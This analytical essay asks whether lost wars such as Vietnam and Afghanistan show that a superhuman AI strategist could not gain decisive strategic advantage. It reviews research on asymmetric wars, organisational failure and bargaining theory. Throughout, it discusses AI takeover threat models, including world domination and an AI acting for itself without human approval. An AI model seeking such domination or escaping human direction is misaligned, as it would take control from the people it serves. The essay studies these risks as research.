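# Do the defeats of well-informed militaries show limits on a superhuman AI strategist?

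## The argument from lost wars and its terms

The argument from lost wars uses military history to draw a conclusion about artificial intelligence. Several times since 1945, a great power with better spies, more analysts and more advanced weapons than its opponent has still lost. Some people infer that superior intelligence does not bring decisive power, and that even a superhuman strategist (an AI that plans and decides in conflicts better than the best human leaders and staffs) could fail to dominate its human opponents. Much of the fear about advanced AI assumes that superior intelligence does bring decisive power, so if the inference is sound, that fear is less justified.

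The argument from lost wars tends to come up in passing. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that on several occasions in the last 300 years one state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. Kokotajlo reasoned that if AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of three years, or even a few months, might let one AI project conquer its contemporaries. A reader objected that the United States had roughly a thirty-year lead when it invaded Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989, yet the invasion still ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan and said he was not sure what it taught about AI.

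### Vietnam and Afghanistan

In Vietnam the United States tried to keep a non-communist government in power in Saigon against a southern insurgency and the North Vietnamese army behind it. Combat units arrived in 1965, and by early 1969 more than half a million American troops were in the country. They controlled the air over the South and won most of the large battles. They intercepted enemy radio traffic, photographed the jungle, questioned prisoners and dropped sensors along the supply trails through Laos to detect passing trucks. A computer system in Saigon scored the security of thousands of hamlets. In early 1968 the communist side attacked towns all over the South in the Tet offensive. It took very heavy losses but did lasting damage to American confidence that the war was nearly over. The United States signed a peace agreement in January 1973 and pulled out its remaining troops. North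 Vietnamese forces took Saigon in April 1975.

The Afghan war began in October 2001, after al-Qaeda, which the Taliban government sheltered, attacked New York and Washington. Several weeks of strategic bombing achieved little, according to Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*; the Taliban fell once American aircraft began supporting local fighters led by small special-forces teams. Over the next twenty years the United States had drones, satellites, phone intercepts and, at the peak, about 100,000 troops, and it built and paid for an Afghan army. The Taliban learned to survive air attack in their havens in Pakistan and in the districts they were winning back. They took Kabul in August 2021, before the last American troops had left, and the aircraft the Americans had given the Afghan government barely slowed them. Jacoby (2021), in *When the CIA gets it wrong*, reports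 that a Wall Street Journal review of nearly two dozen intelligence assessments found "scattershot" judgements of how long the Afghan army and government would last and no forecast of the rapid takeover. The 19FortyFive opinion piece *Don't Ignore the CIA's Intelligence Failure on Afghanistan* (2021) adds that the CIA appears to have missed Taliban shadow governors who were already in place, with staff, to run the provinces.

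### The inference, premise by premise

Written out, the argument runs:

1. Powers with better information than their opponents have often lost wars.
2. What defeated them was not a lack of information or analysis.
3. The same obstacle would bind a superhuman AI.
4. So superior intelligence need not give a decisive advantage.

Premise 1 is about frequency, which two famous defeats cannot establish. Premise 2 is about causes, and Afghanistan casts some doubt on it. If the agencies misjudged the Afghan army and overlooked the shadow governors, then analysis was lacking somewhere, even if nobody can say that better analysis would have saved Kabul. Premise 3 extends the argument from people to machines, which the wars alone cannot justify. Anyone making the argument also has to explain what the obstacle was and why greater intelligence would not find a way around it.

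The conclusion is also weak, because "need not" only denies a guarantee, and a person who worries about AI can accept that without worrying any less. A more persuasive argument would show that superior intelligence *probably* would not bring decisive power. That would require evidence about how often the better-informed side loses and how closely its position resembles an AI's. One difference between the two positions helps the argument, since in both wars the United States had more money, men and firepower as well as more information, while an AI with only superior intelligence would start with less.

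### Information, intelligence, understanding, control

Some of the argument's appeal comes from confusing two meanings of "intelligence", which can be either what spy agencies produce or a mental ability. The United States had plenty of intelligence from its agencies in Vietnam, but people expect a superhuman AI to have the mental ability. Premises 1 and 2 concern an information advantage, meaning one side's lead in collecting, processing and analysing facts about a conflict, while the conclusion is about mental ability.

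Suppose an officer's patrols keep hitting roadside bombs outside one village. His drones give him information about which men leave their houses at night and where they go. Intelligence is the capacity to reason from such facts to conclusions and plans, so a cleverer officer might work out from the same footage where the next bomb will be. (*AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, describes intelligence in much this way, as taking in observations and reasoning from them to actions.) Understanding would mean knowing why the villagers never report the bombers, whether from fear, kinship or hatred of the local police chief, and knowing it well enough to predict what they would do if the chief left. Drones can't film that, though a clever officer may learn it sooner because he asks better questions. Control would mean being able to get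 the villagers to report the bombers and to keep doing so after he has gone home. He could understand the village perfectly and still lack control if the police chief is the president's cousin and the officer has no power to dismiss him.

More intelligence clearly helps turn information into understanding, but it is much less clear whether it helps turn understanding into control. "Control" is also hard to define, as Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the case that AI could destroy humanity. Grace also objects that one party can gain control without another losing it.

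A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in capability large enough to allow complete domination of all rivals. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdraws one of the key arguments of his 2019 post but keeps Bostrom's wording, advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, such an advantage is relative to its time, since a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant party might also have to be safe from every present and future attack. The Vietnam War shows a similar gap between destruction and control, since the United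 States could have destroyed North Vietnam with nuclear weapons at any point in the war but could not make the South Vietnamese loyal to Saigon.

Such an advantage would still take more than thinking. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* asks of any proposed route, among other things, what materials it needs, how long somebody would have to control the AI, and what counters exist. However good the plan, a bioweapon needs a laboratory and a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium.

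### From collection to political result

A chain of steps connects a fact on the ground to the outcome of a war, and the dispute over the lost wars is largely about which step failed. In the case of the trucks on the Laotian trails, a sensor picks up engine noise (collection). Analysts estimate how many trucks are getting through (analysis). The president does or does not conclude that the North is running short of supplies (a leader's belief), and orders more bombing or less (a decision). Aircrews, ground units and the allied government's officials carry out the order, well or badly (execution by agents). The North Vietnamese move the traffic to other tracks (the enemy's response). The government in Saigon either becomes more secure or does not (the political result).

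A failure at any point can lose the war, but different failures have different implications for AI. If analysts miscounted the trucks, a better analyst would have helped, and an AI might well be a better analyst. If the count was right and the president ignored it, the problem lay in the relationship between experts and leaders. If everybody on the American side did well and North Vietnam adapted, or if destroying any number of trucks would not have made Saigon's government legitimate, it is hard to see how a smarter strategist in Washington would have helped, except perhaps by advising the US to stay out.

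The steps do not divide cleanly into early ones that reflect human failings and late ones that reflect the nature of war. There are some facts no one can collect, such as what a villager will do next year when he does not know himself. And execution depends partly on allies whom the stronger power does not command.

Military writers often use a shorter scheme, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act, then repeat). The security scholar Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, uses it to argue that machines cannot take over the whole cycle. Sensors now observe more than ever, automated weapons act fast and at a distance, and AI fills in missing data by statistical prediction. But he argues that judgement about goals, values and meanings guides the cycle, and he thinks this remains as human a job as it was in the Bronze Age. One danger he lists is that governments will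 stumble into "long bloody wars that AI fails to win". His case relies, however, on his belief that the chance of AI exceeding people in every cognitive task is close to zero. He does not assume a superhuman strategist and then show that it would lose. Someone who does assume one will want a reason to think it would lack judgement.

### Who blames what

On the institutional reading, well-informed powers lost because of failings in human organisations that a superhuman AI would avoid. According to *The US continues to lose wars because no one listens*, the political scientists Richard Betts and Robert Jervis trace the worst American intelligence failures more to the leaders who read the reports than to the agencies that write them, which places the failure in what leaders believe. The claim that an AI would do better needs separate support. An AI has no career to protect, but it might still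 have a human superior who does.

*Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity*, a 2026 column about the American and Israeli war on Iran, seems to make the argument from lost wars. It cites the Vietnamese, the Iraqi insurgents and the Taliban as opponents who beat far better-armed American forces, and observes that AI did not bring a quick victory over Iran either. But it also maintains that any reasonably competent foreign policy professional could have foreseen Iran's simple tactics, and that the administration had dismissed many such professionals. If so, the administration lacked competent advice, which a good AI might provide.

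On the limits reading, these powers lost because nobody can predict or control adversarial politics well enough. The political writer Richard Hanania makes the underlying point without discussing wars, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Richard Hanania on AGI risk* (2023). He supposes that a person with an IQ of 120 will talk more sense than a person with an IQ of 80 about how the United States could bring democracy to China, but he doubts that an IQ of 160 adds much to 120, because the problem is too hard. The blogger who reprinted the passage largely agrees and calls the point Hayekian, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no central planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* goes further and claims that most human problems have no vastly more efficient solutions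 for a greater intelligence to find. Barak and Edelman base a related view on how unpredictable large social systems are. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the idea of superintelligence itself, and AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this along with five of their other theses.

The difficulty for all of them is that a lost war looks the same whether no winning strategy existed or one existed and nobody found it. Hanania partly concedes this by adding "at least on the scales we're used to" to his claim that no amount of intelligence could achieve certain political aims.

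Grace's version is broader and may be the most careful. She grants that intelligence helps an agent gain power, but so do money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty, and she knows of no reason why a lead in intelligence should eventually beat a lead in the rest. She points out that people with an IQ of 130 earn, very roughly, $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, that elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than the people who elect them, and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. This evidence is suggestive, but it describes individuals who live under law and mostly want things other than power. Grace does not rule out that intelligence could be enough. She writes that AI systems that together were slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but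 that systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

Some people object to both readings on the ground that the cases are uninformative. Presidents, generals and guerrillas are all human, they argue, and too close in ability for their wars to show what a much larger gap would do. They prefer to compare humans with other animals. Grace answers that human abilities differ more than this objection assumes, and gives chess as her example. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disputes that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, an article from the Marine Corps University, gives a different reason to set the history aside, which is that war is a human construction and a superintelligent machine might conceive of something outside it. That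 is possible, but it does not indicate which side the novelty would favour.

### An AI that advises and an AI that acts

The argument from lost wars usually skips a distinction that Barak and Edelman draw between two ways a company could use a very capable AI. An "AI Advisor" simulates the effects of decisions and suggests some, but people decide, and the AI has to explain its advice in terms they can check, for example that selling a product at a loss will raise market share. An "AI CEO" chooses the long-term strategy itself. Its plan may have no short justification, just as the only full explanation of a queen sacrifice in chess may be an enormous tree of moves and replies, so people would have to follow it blindly for years before seeing any benefit. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that strategies of this second kind would work in the real world, and they doubt that a sensible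 board would trust an AI that much.

In war, an AI adviser would collect and analyze intelligence, but people would still decide what to believe and what to do, and then carry out those decisions. The institutional reading is therefore evidence against expecting much from an adviser. If presidents disregarded good analysis from people, they can disregard it from a machine, especially if they cannot follow its reasoning. An AI that made the decisions itself would not need to persuade a leader, so wars lost because leaders disregarded analysis are not evidence about it. Wars lost because the enemy adapted, or because the population would not be won over, are evidence of limits on both kinds of AI.

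An AI actor would still face some of the difficulties that human strategists face. Unless it has machines for everything, it must work through soldiers, officials and perhaps a client government, which is a local government that an outside power supports and works through but that has its own interests. Its opponents would also be better equipped than the Taliban were. Barak and Edelman think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term plans and people who have capable AI tools of their own. The weaker side in Vietnam and Afghanistan had nothing like the stronger side's means of analysis.

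## How often the stronger and better-informed side loses

Premise 1 of the argument is that powers with better information than their opponents have often lost wars. Political scientists have counted how often much stronger powers lose to much weaker ones, which is close to what the premise describes.

### Lopsided wars since 1800

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. Great powers rarely commit everything to one war, so he halved the stronger side's figure and classed a war as asymmetric if the result was still at least five times the weaker side's figure. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. With the American figure halved, the ratio is about 50 to 1.

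In his 2005 book of the same title, Arreguín-Toft counted 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003. The stronger side won 71.5% of them, so strength helps. But the stronger side's success rate fell every half-century, from 88.2% in wars that began before 1850 to 79.5% from 1850 to 1899, 65.1% from 1900 to 1949 and 48.8% from 1950 to 1999. An essay from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences suggests that the trend has continued since.

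The figure that people remember is the one for the last period, when the stronger side won 21 of 43 wars. One more win would have put its share back above half, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a loss. In the 2001 article, Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and wars that were still going on as losses for the stronger side.

He explains the weaker side's victories by strategy. A direct approach attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one attacks the enemy's will to fight. Guerrillas do the latter by avoiding battle and wearing down the invader, and strong states do it by brutalising or bombing civilians. When both sides take the same approach, the weaker side has no protection from the other's greater power, and the stronger side won 76% of these wars. When the approaches differ, wars last longer (4.9 years on average, against 2.7) and the stronger side's public or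 elites lose patience, and the weaker side won 63% of these.

If that is right, it probably helps a superhuman strategist. Arreguín-Toft writes that a side able to predict its enemy's strategy can greatly improve its chances by choosing the right counter. But he adds that armies can't switch strategies freely, because they have trained and equipped themselves for one kind of war.

However, the theory's percentages for opposed wars rest on only 22 cases, compared with 151 matched wars, according to a table from the book that the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduced in a reading note. The weaker side won about 14 of the 22, but it also won about 35 of the 151, so roughly seven in ten of its victories came in wars that the theory predicts it would lose. Strategy also explains little of the decline in the stronger side's win rate. Opposed wars rose from 5.9% of the total before 1850 to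 22.2% after 1950. Given the win rates above, that shift should have lowered the stronger side's win rate by six or seven percentage points, but the rate fell by nearly forty.

The classification of wars may also be partly circular. The Vietnam War involved four combinations of strategy at once, including big conventional battles that the Americans won. Arreguín-Toft classed the whole war as opposed because, on balance, the guerrilla contest decided it, but one can judge that only after seeing who won.

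### States against insurgents

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, objected that Arreguín-Toft had combined several kinds of war and that his simple comparisons could not control for other causes. They studied only insurgencies, using 286 cases from 1800 to 2005. In each case, the rebels fought as guerrillas and the war caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side.

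Great powers defeated insurgents in nearly 81% of cases before the First World War and in 40% of cases after it. Other states did about the same, winning 80% before and 33% after. The great powers' better intelligence services and greater resources may still have helped them a lot, while fighting as foreign occupiers hurt them. Great powers tend to fight insurgents in other people's countries, and Lyall and Wilson found that being a foreign occupier cut the expected chance of victory by 59% in wars since 1918.

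A state counts as winning only if it destroys the insurgent organisation or ends the war without political concessions, and as losing if it grants all or nearly all of the rebels' demands. Anything in between is a draw, but the percentages above count draws as losses. One draw is Colombia's settlement with the M-19 rebels, who gave up their weapons and became a political party. Few people would put that in the same category as the fall of Saigon. The 40% win rate therefore doesn't mean that states were defeated in the other 60% of wars.

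Lyall and Wilson think the nineteenth-century figures are incomplete too, because states wiped out some insurgents so thoroughly that little record of them remains. Including those cases would make the older armies look even more successful.

They attribute the decline to mechanisation, measured as the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. In wars since 1918, the most mechanised quarter of armies had a 50% lower expected chance of victory than the least mechanised quarter, although the margin of error runs from 7% to 89%. National power (a mix of army size, military spending, industry and population) predicted success up to the First World War but not after it.

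### What the stronger side wanted

Sullivan (2007), in *War Aims and War Outcomes*, distinguishes between aims the stronger side can achieve by brute force alone, such as driving an army out of a territory, and aims that need the target to cooperate, such as getting a population to support a new government. According to the University of Georgia's *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts*, she examined all 122 wars and interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. The stronger country failed to get what it wanted in 39% of them.

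Military interventions failed much more often when their aim depended on the target's compliance. The Scholars Strategy Network profile *Patricia L. Sullivan* reports that these interventions lasted 36 months on average and fewer than half eventually succeeded, while brute-force interventions lasted 15 months on average and 75% succeeded.

Sullivan's statistical model gave the Soviet Union a 7% chance of success in Afghanistan and the United States a 93% chance in the Gulf War of 1991. For Iraq, it estimated an almost 70% chance of removing Saddam Hussein, but just under 26% for keeping a new government in power without popular support. The army, the satellites and the enemy's country were the same in both calculations. The model was right in 80% of conflicts, compared with 61% for always picking the stronger side.

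This study may be the most useful of the three for thinking about AI, because it indicates where superiority stops helping. A strategist could be superb at removing a government without being much better than anyone else at making people loyal to its replacement. The difference between these tasks also means that whether a power "lost" depends on what it wanted.

Anyone citing the 2026 American and Israeli war on Iran as evidence against the value of superior intelligence would have to say whether the attackers failed to find and destroy targets or failed to make Iran's government accept terms. Better intelligence helps an attacker find and destroy targets, but destroying them does not guarantee that the government will accept terms.

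### Strength is not information

Arreguín-Toft measured people and troops, Lyall and Wilson measured vehicles, and Sullivan compared major powers with weaker opponents, so their studies do not establish how often the better-informed side loses. On Arreguín-Toft's measure, a huge empire with poor maps and no spies counts as the strong side. The United States had far better technical intelligence than its enemy in Vietnam, but the European columns that marched into unfamiliar country in the 1840s may not all have had that advantage.

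It may be impossible to say which side was better informed. The Americans could count trucks on the Laotian trails, while the guerrillas knew which villagers would hide them. Lyall and Wilson argue that mechanised armies live apart from the local population and learn too little from it. If they are right, many of the defeats in their data happened to the *worse*-informed side, at least on the matters that decided the war, and those defeats do not support premise 1. Their thesis is disputed, though. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, reasoned that mechanisation should affect how many civilians die in such wars, but found no relationship for the years 1989 to 2016.

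A proper test would record what each side in each war knew beforehand about the other's forces, plans and willingness to suffer. It would then compare how the two sides fared in wars where they were equally strong but one knew more. Otherwise, we cannot tell whether information failed to help or whether it helped but something else outweighed it.

Using strength as a stand-in for information also weakens the conclusion about AI. These studies show that having more men and machines does not guarantee victory. Someone who fears a superhuman strategist can accept that, because it leaves room for cleverness to matter more. One could reasonably say that North Vietnam beat a stronger army through better strategy. Its leaders studied their defeats in the large battles of the mid-1960s and saw that American firepower would destroy their regular units in almost any even fight. So they had their troops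 get so close to the Americans that aircraft and artillery could not fire safely, and they moved more of their resources into the guerrilla war.

### The wars that did not happen

All these win rates come from wars, which are an unrepresentative sample of disputes between strong and weak sides. The standard explanation, from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starts from the fact that war destroys lives and resources, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting.

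Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100. The stronger has a 70% chance of winning all of it, and each side would lose 10 in a war, whoever wins. If they fight, the stronger country can expect 70 minus 10, or 60, and the weaker 30 minus 10, or 20. Any division that gives the stronger country between 60 and 80 leaves both better off than a war would.

One reason countries still fight, according to Fearon, is private information. Suppose the weaker country has dug tunnels that the stronger one has not noticed, and it puts its own chances of winning at 60%. It expects 50 from a war, so it will not let the stronger country have more than 50. The stronger country still insists on at least 60, so no deal is possible. The weaker country could reveal its tunnels, but then the stronger one would bomb them. Claiming to have tunnels would convince nobody, since a country without any would claim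 the same. The other reason Fearon gives is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, even one they both like.

Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that wars are hard to predict because whether a dispute becomes a war depends on something the parties themselves are uncertain about. If some visible condition, such as a large imbalance in troops, reliably led to war, the governments involved would see it too and adjust their offers. The title refers to the statistical term for the part of an outcome that the variables leave unexplained. Coletta and Gartzke (2003), in *Testing War in the Error Term*, reported a mistake in the article's proof, which was a numerical example based on Fearon's model. With the mistake corrected, large samples seem less useful for testing such theories than Gartzke had thought.

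Gartzke was writing about how wars start, but the same reasoning also applies to who wins them. When one side is obviously superior, the other tends to concede, so the wars that do occur are disproportionately those in which the superiority was in doubt. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the observed cases are not a fair sample of all cases.

A superior power can lose a larger share of its wars even as it becomes more dominant, because its war record leaves out the disputes in which the other side concedes. Suppose it has 100 disputes, of which 80 end in concession and 20 in war, and it wins 10 of the wars. It has prevailed in 90 disputes, but anyone who studies only its wars will find that it wins half of them. If it then becomes stronger, so that 95 opponents concede and only 5 fight, and it beats 2 of those 5, its win rate in war falls to 40% while it prevails in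 97 disputes out of 100.

Nobody knows whether this explains any of the real decline since 1800, because the concessions are hard to list. Some evidence suggests that selection is far from complete. If weak countries fought only when the outcome was in serious doubt, the stronger side should win about half its wars, but before 1850 it won 88%. Many weaker sides evidently fought when their prospects were terrible. Some probably misjudged the odds. Others faced conquest and had nothing to offer that would have satisfied the conqueror, or expected (as in Fearon's problem of trust) that one concession would only bring the next demand.

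The missing cases can also make strong powers look better than they are. Suppose that on another 60 occasions the superior power wanted something but never demanded it because it foresaw a ruinous war. It would then have got its way in 90 cases out of 160, or 56%. Anyone who cites the selection effect to dismiss the lost wars should also count these cases.

Selection should be weaker when the advantage is in information. Everyone can see an army massing at a border, and its presence may win a concession without fighting. Reading the enemy's messages is valuable only while the enemy does not know about it, so it is hard to use as a threat. A power with a hidden advantage may therefore have to fight opponents who would have given in had they understood their position. An AI that could not show its ability without revealing its plans would have the same problem.

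Even so, the argument from lost wars tends to leave out concessions like the 80 in this example. If the question is whether superior intelligence brings power, those concessions count as power just as the 10 victories do.

### Losing and giving up

The political scientist Andrew Mack offered a different explanation of these defeats in his 1975 article *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. As Arreguín-Toft summarises it, a great power fighting a small one does not care very much about winning because its survival is not at risk, while the small one cares a great deal because it is fighting for survival. When the war goes badly or drags on, the public in a democracy, or rival elites in a dictatorship, will force the great power's leaders to give up. Mack therefore argues that the stronger side loses because it is less determined, and that it is less determined because it is so much stronger.

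Arreguín-Toft doubts that strong powers care as little as Mack's theory assumes. Britain fought the Boers in South Africa because it believed that the route to India, and so the empire, depended on controlling the Cape. American leaders thought their country's standing as leader of the free world was at stake in Vietnam. He also points out that Mack's theory predicts a steady rate of upsets for any given ratio of power, whereas the rate has risen. Sullivan's counterexample is the Gulf War of 1991, which the United States won easily although many analysts had expected a hard fight against a highly determined Iraqi army. That fits her theory, in which determination matters most when the aim requires cooperation.

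Still, Mack's account does fit the end of the American war in Vietnam. No enemy army drove the Americans out, and Saigon fell only two years after they left. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had concluded in 1967 that North Vietnam might give up at some level of losses, but that inflicting them would amount to virtual genocide. So in one sense the United States could have won, but stopped fighting because victory would have taken more lives, its own and other people's, than it was prepared to accept.

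Other powers accepted such prices. Arreguín-Toft calls systematic violence against civilians "barbarism" and finds that it has often worked against guerrillas. In the South African War, as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in British concentration camps. This is uncomfortable for the limits reading, since some strong powers lost because they would not do what control required. (It is not simply a matter of democracies being squeamish, since Lyall and Wilson found a link between democracy and defeat only in wars after 1945.)

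However, saying "they chose to stop" can understate the stronger side's defeat. Guerrillas try to make continuing the war worse for the stronger side than giving up, and when it withdraws for that reason, they have beaten it in the way they intended. The stronger side chose to leave only in the sense that a company chooses to leave a market where it loses money every year.

The distinction matters for AI because a side can be intelligent without being patient. An AI adviser would be working for a government whose voters tire of war as quickly as they do now, so it could run out of time however good its plans were. An AI acting for itself might not get tired and might not have McNamara's scruples, so a war that the United States lost by giving up is weak evidence about what such an AI could do.

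Better judgement might also have helped before the war began. Sullivan's theory is that strong states are more likely to underestimate the cost of victory when the outcome depends heavily on the other side's determination. A strategist that estimated this cost correctly would decline some of these wars, which would raise its win rate without adding any victories.

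## Organisational failure as the explanation

The figures on lopsided wars don't show why the stronger side loses. The institutional explanation is that the stronger side's own army and ministries are at fault, and much of the best evidence for this comes from people who worked in or audited the American effort in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

Komer (1972), in *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, asked why almost 550,000 American troops and more than $150 billion had achieved so little in Vietnam. He had helped run "pacification" there, the attempt to protect villages from the insurgents and win them over to Saigon. He writes that realistic and gloomy analysis had reached the highest levels in Washington by March 1964, so he did not think ignorance at the top was the main problem. By then, he writes, official policy already called for political reform and rural security as well as fighting, but the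 organisations that had to carry it out mostly did what they already knew how to do.

### Habit and forgetting

The US Army had trained and equipped mainly to fight the Soviet Union in central Europe. It fought in much the same way in Vietnam, sending large units with heavy firepower to look for enemy regulars, who often slipped away. Military intelligence officers concentrated on the size and location of these regular units and neglected the political organisation that ran the insurgency. The Navy and Air Force preferred expensive Phantom jets to propeller aircraft because using the jets in Vietnam helped them get more. Komer cites a rough Pentagon budget for 1968, in which almost $14 billion went on bombing and offensive operations and only $850 million on pacification and on repairing and developing the South. Civilians also adapted slowly. The State Department went on treating Saigon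 as a normal allied government even when it was falling apart.

Krepinevich's *The Army and Vietnam* calls the soldiers' version of this habit the Army Concept. According to Kirkus Reviews, the concept combined a focus on conventional war with a reliance on massive firepower to keep American casualties low. Krepinevich, himself an Army major, thinks the concept served the country well in the world wars but was wholly unsuited to Vietnam. In his account, the Army had enough information about the enemy but failed to adapt to plain evidence of how the enemy fought. That supports premise 2 of the argument from lost wars, but it also undermines premise 3, because a machine might not have the Army's habits.

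Americans rarely stayed in Vietnam long enough for their army to learn new habits. Soldiers served for twelve months, and most combat commands lasted no more than six. Komer attributes these short tours to fairness, morale and the services' wish to give as many officers as possible some experience of war. As a result, intelligence officers and advisers left almost as soon as they had learned their jobs. John Paul Vann, one of the earliest American advisers, complained that the United States had "one year's experience twelve times over". Career incentives made the problem worse, because ambitious officers wanted to command American units rather than advise the Vietnamese.

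Forty years later the same thing happened in Afghanistan. John Sopko headed SIGAR, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, which Congress had created to audit the money spent there. In a speech at the Army War College (SIGAR, 2018), he quoted Vann and called the yearly turnover of staff an "annual lobotomy". In his testimony to Congress, *U.S. Lessons Learned in Afghanistan* (Sopko, 2020), he said his staff had found a 1988 study of American aid to Afghanistan between 1950 and 1979, commissioned by the American aid agency, USAID. Many of its lessons would still have been useful in the early 2000s, but his staff could not find anyone at USAID or the State Department who knew it existed.

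### Bodies, dollars and good news

The American strategy in Vietnam was attrition, which meant trying to wear the enemy down by killing his troops. Headquarters therefore counted bodies, and compared the numbers killed and the weapons captured on each side. Commanders who were judged by the body count had a reason to inflate it, to count dead civilians as guerrillas, or to fight where killing was easy rather than where it was useful. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, an American division reported almost 10,900 enemy dead but only 748 captured weapons. The gap suggests that many of the dead were civilians.

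Even an honest count of the enemy dead would have been a poor guide to who was winning. Komer points out that the enemy could limit their losses by avoiding battle and could replace many of the men they lost with recruits and troops from the North. Pentagon analysts argued in early 1968 that the enemy could keep this up indefinitely. Better reporting would have corrected false counts, but somebody still had to notice that the outcome of the war did not depend on the number of dead.

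According to Sopko, the equivalent measure in Afghanistan was how much officials had spent on reconstruction, which led them to ask for more money. They also exaggerated the results. USAID claimed that Afghan life expectancy had risen by 22 years between 2002 and 2010, but a later World Health Organization report put the rise at six years for men and eight for women. USAID also claimed an 80% fall in deaths in childbirth, but its starting figure came from a survey of four of the country's 360 districts. When Sopko asked three departments for their ten best and ten worst projects, none gave him the lists.

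The Afghanistan Papers, which The Washington Post published in 2019, suggest that the military did this too. The Congressional Research Service's *The Washington Post’s “Afghanistan Papers” and U.S. Policy* describes them as about 1,900 pages of notes and transcripts from SIGAR's interviews with more than 400 people, and about 190 short memos by Donald Rumsfeld, the former defense secretary. Bob Crowley, a colonel who advised American commanders on counterinsurgency in 2013 and 2014, told SIGAR, "Every data point was altered to present the best picture possible."

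Critics have questioned how much the papers prove. War on the Rocks objected that Rumsfeld's memos cover less than a third of the war, and that a charge of consistent deception needs a more representative set of documents. USIP found that many interviewees had already said in public what they told SIGAR in private. The government also published some of the bad news itself. SIGAR's last head, Gene Aloise, said of its public quarterly reports that "you could predict the future based on what we were saying" (Defense One, 2025). So optimistic reporting may have misled voters, and leaders who wanted to believe it, but a president who looked for the truth could still find it.

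### Reformed armies that lost and unreformed ones that won

If these failings caused the defeats, armies that corrected them should have done much better. Komer's model is Malaya, where the British and the local authorities closely integrated the management of soldiers, police and civilian officials and defeated a communist insurgency. But Britain ruled Malaya. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Coming of Counterinsurgency* notes that the British controlled domestic policy there as well as the fighting, whereas the Americans in Vietnam depended on a government with little interest in removing the causes of dissent. North Vietnam also directed and supplied the war in the South. Good management may have been necessary in Malaya, but its success there does not show that it would have been enough elsewhere.

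France is a better test. Its army examined its defeat in Indochina frankly and became more skilful at fighting insurgents. By the end of the 1950s it had broken most of the rebel forces inside Algeria, but Algeria still became independent in 1962. Komer himself cites Algeria as a case of winning the military battle but losing the political struggle.

The Americans also reformed in Vietnam, though late. From 1967 they supported a large pacification programme through a single organisation of soldiers and civilians, and Saigon's position improved between 1969 and 1971. Komer, who helped run the programme and so had reason to think well of it, thinks it contributed to the improvement, but the enemy had also just suffered its worst losses of the war. He thinks the programme would have had its best chance before 1965, although he admits that this is a historical "if". *Learning to Forget* lists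 Krepinevich among several writers who hold that a fuller commitment to counterinsurgency could have changed the result. Perhaps it could have, but Saigon fell in 1975 to North Vietnamese divisions with tanks, which safer villages would not have stopped.

The US Army issued a new counterinsurgency manual in 2006 and applied its ideas in Afghanistan with the extra troops that arrived from 2009. According to one of the SIGAR studies that Sopko summarised, the districts the Army stabilised rarely stayed stable after the coalition's soldiers and civilians left.

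Some armies with similar failings also won. The great powers usually beat insurgents before the First World War, even though their armies were flawed. British officers, for example, bought their commissions until 1871. In the Second World War, Soviet commanders had good reason to fear giving Stalin bad news, and they still beat Germany. The American army that failed in Vietnam easily won the Gulf War of 1991, against the kind of enemy it had prepared for. Bad organisation evidently does more harm in some wars than in others. It seems to do the most when the war differs from the one the army expected, and a superhuman strategist might spot that mismatch early. Lyall and Wilson explain the decline in victories over insurgents by arguing that mechanised armies learn too little about the people around them. That is an organisational failing, so organisational failure could account for some of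 the decline.

SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), which followed seventeen years of audits, partly supports both readings. It lists many American failings, including incoherent strategy, unrealistic deadlines and ignorance of Afghan society. But it adds that many of the former senior officials and others SIGAR spoke to thought America's ambitious goals might have been unachievable with any strategy or any amount of money. Former officials have an obvious motive for saying so, because it clears them of blame. SIGAR has less of a motive, since it had made nearly 1,500 recommendations for doing the job better, yet it also warns against assuming that better technique can make up for a mission with a flawed premise.

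### Leaders who knew the odds

Gelb and Betts (1979) argue in *The Irony of Vietnam* that American policy in Vietnam failed even though the system for making decisions worked. Six administrations agreed that they must not let Vietnam fall to communism. The system prevented this for twenty-five years, until the domestic consensus changed and Congress cut aid to Saigon in 1974 and 1975.

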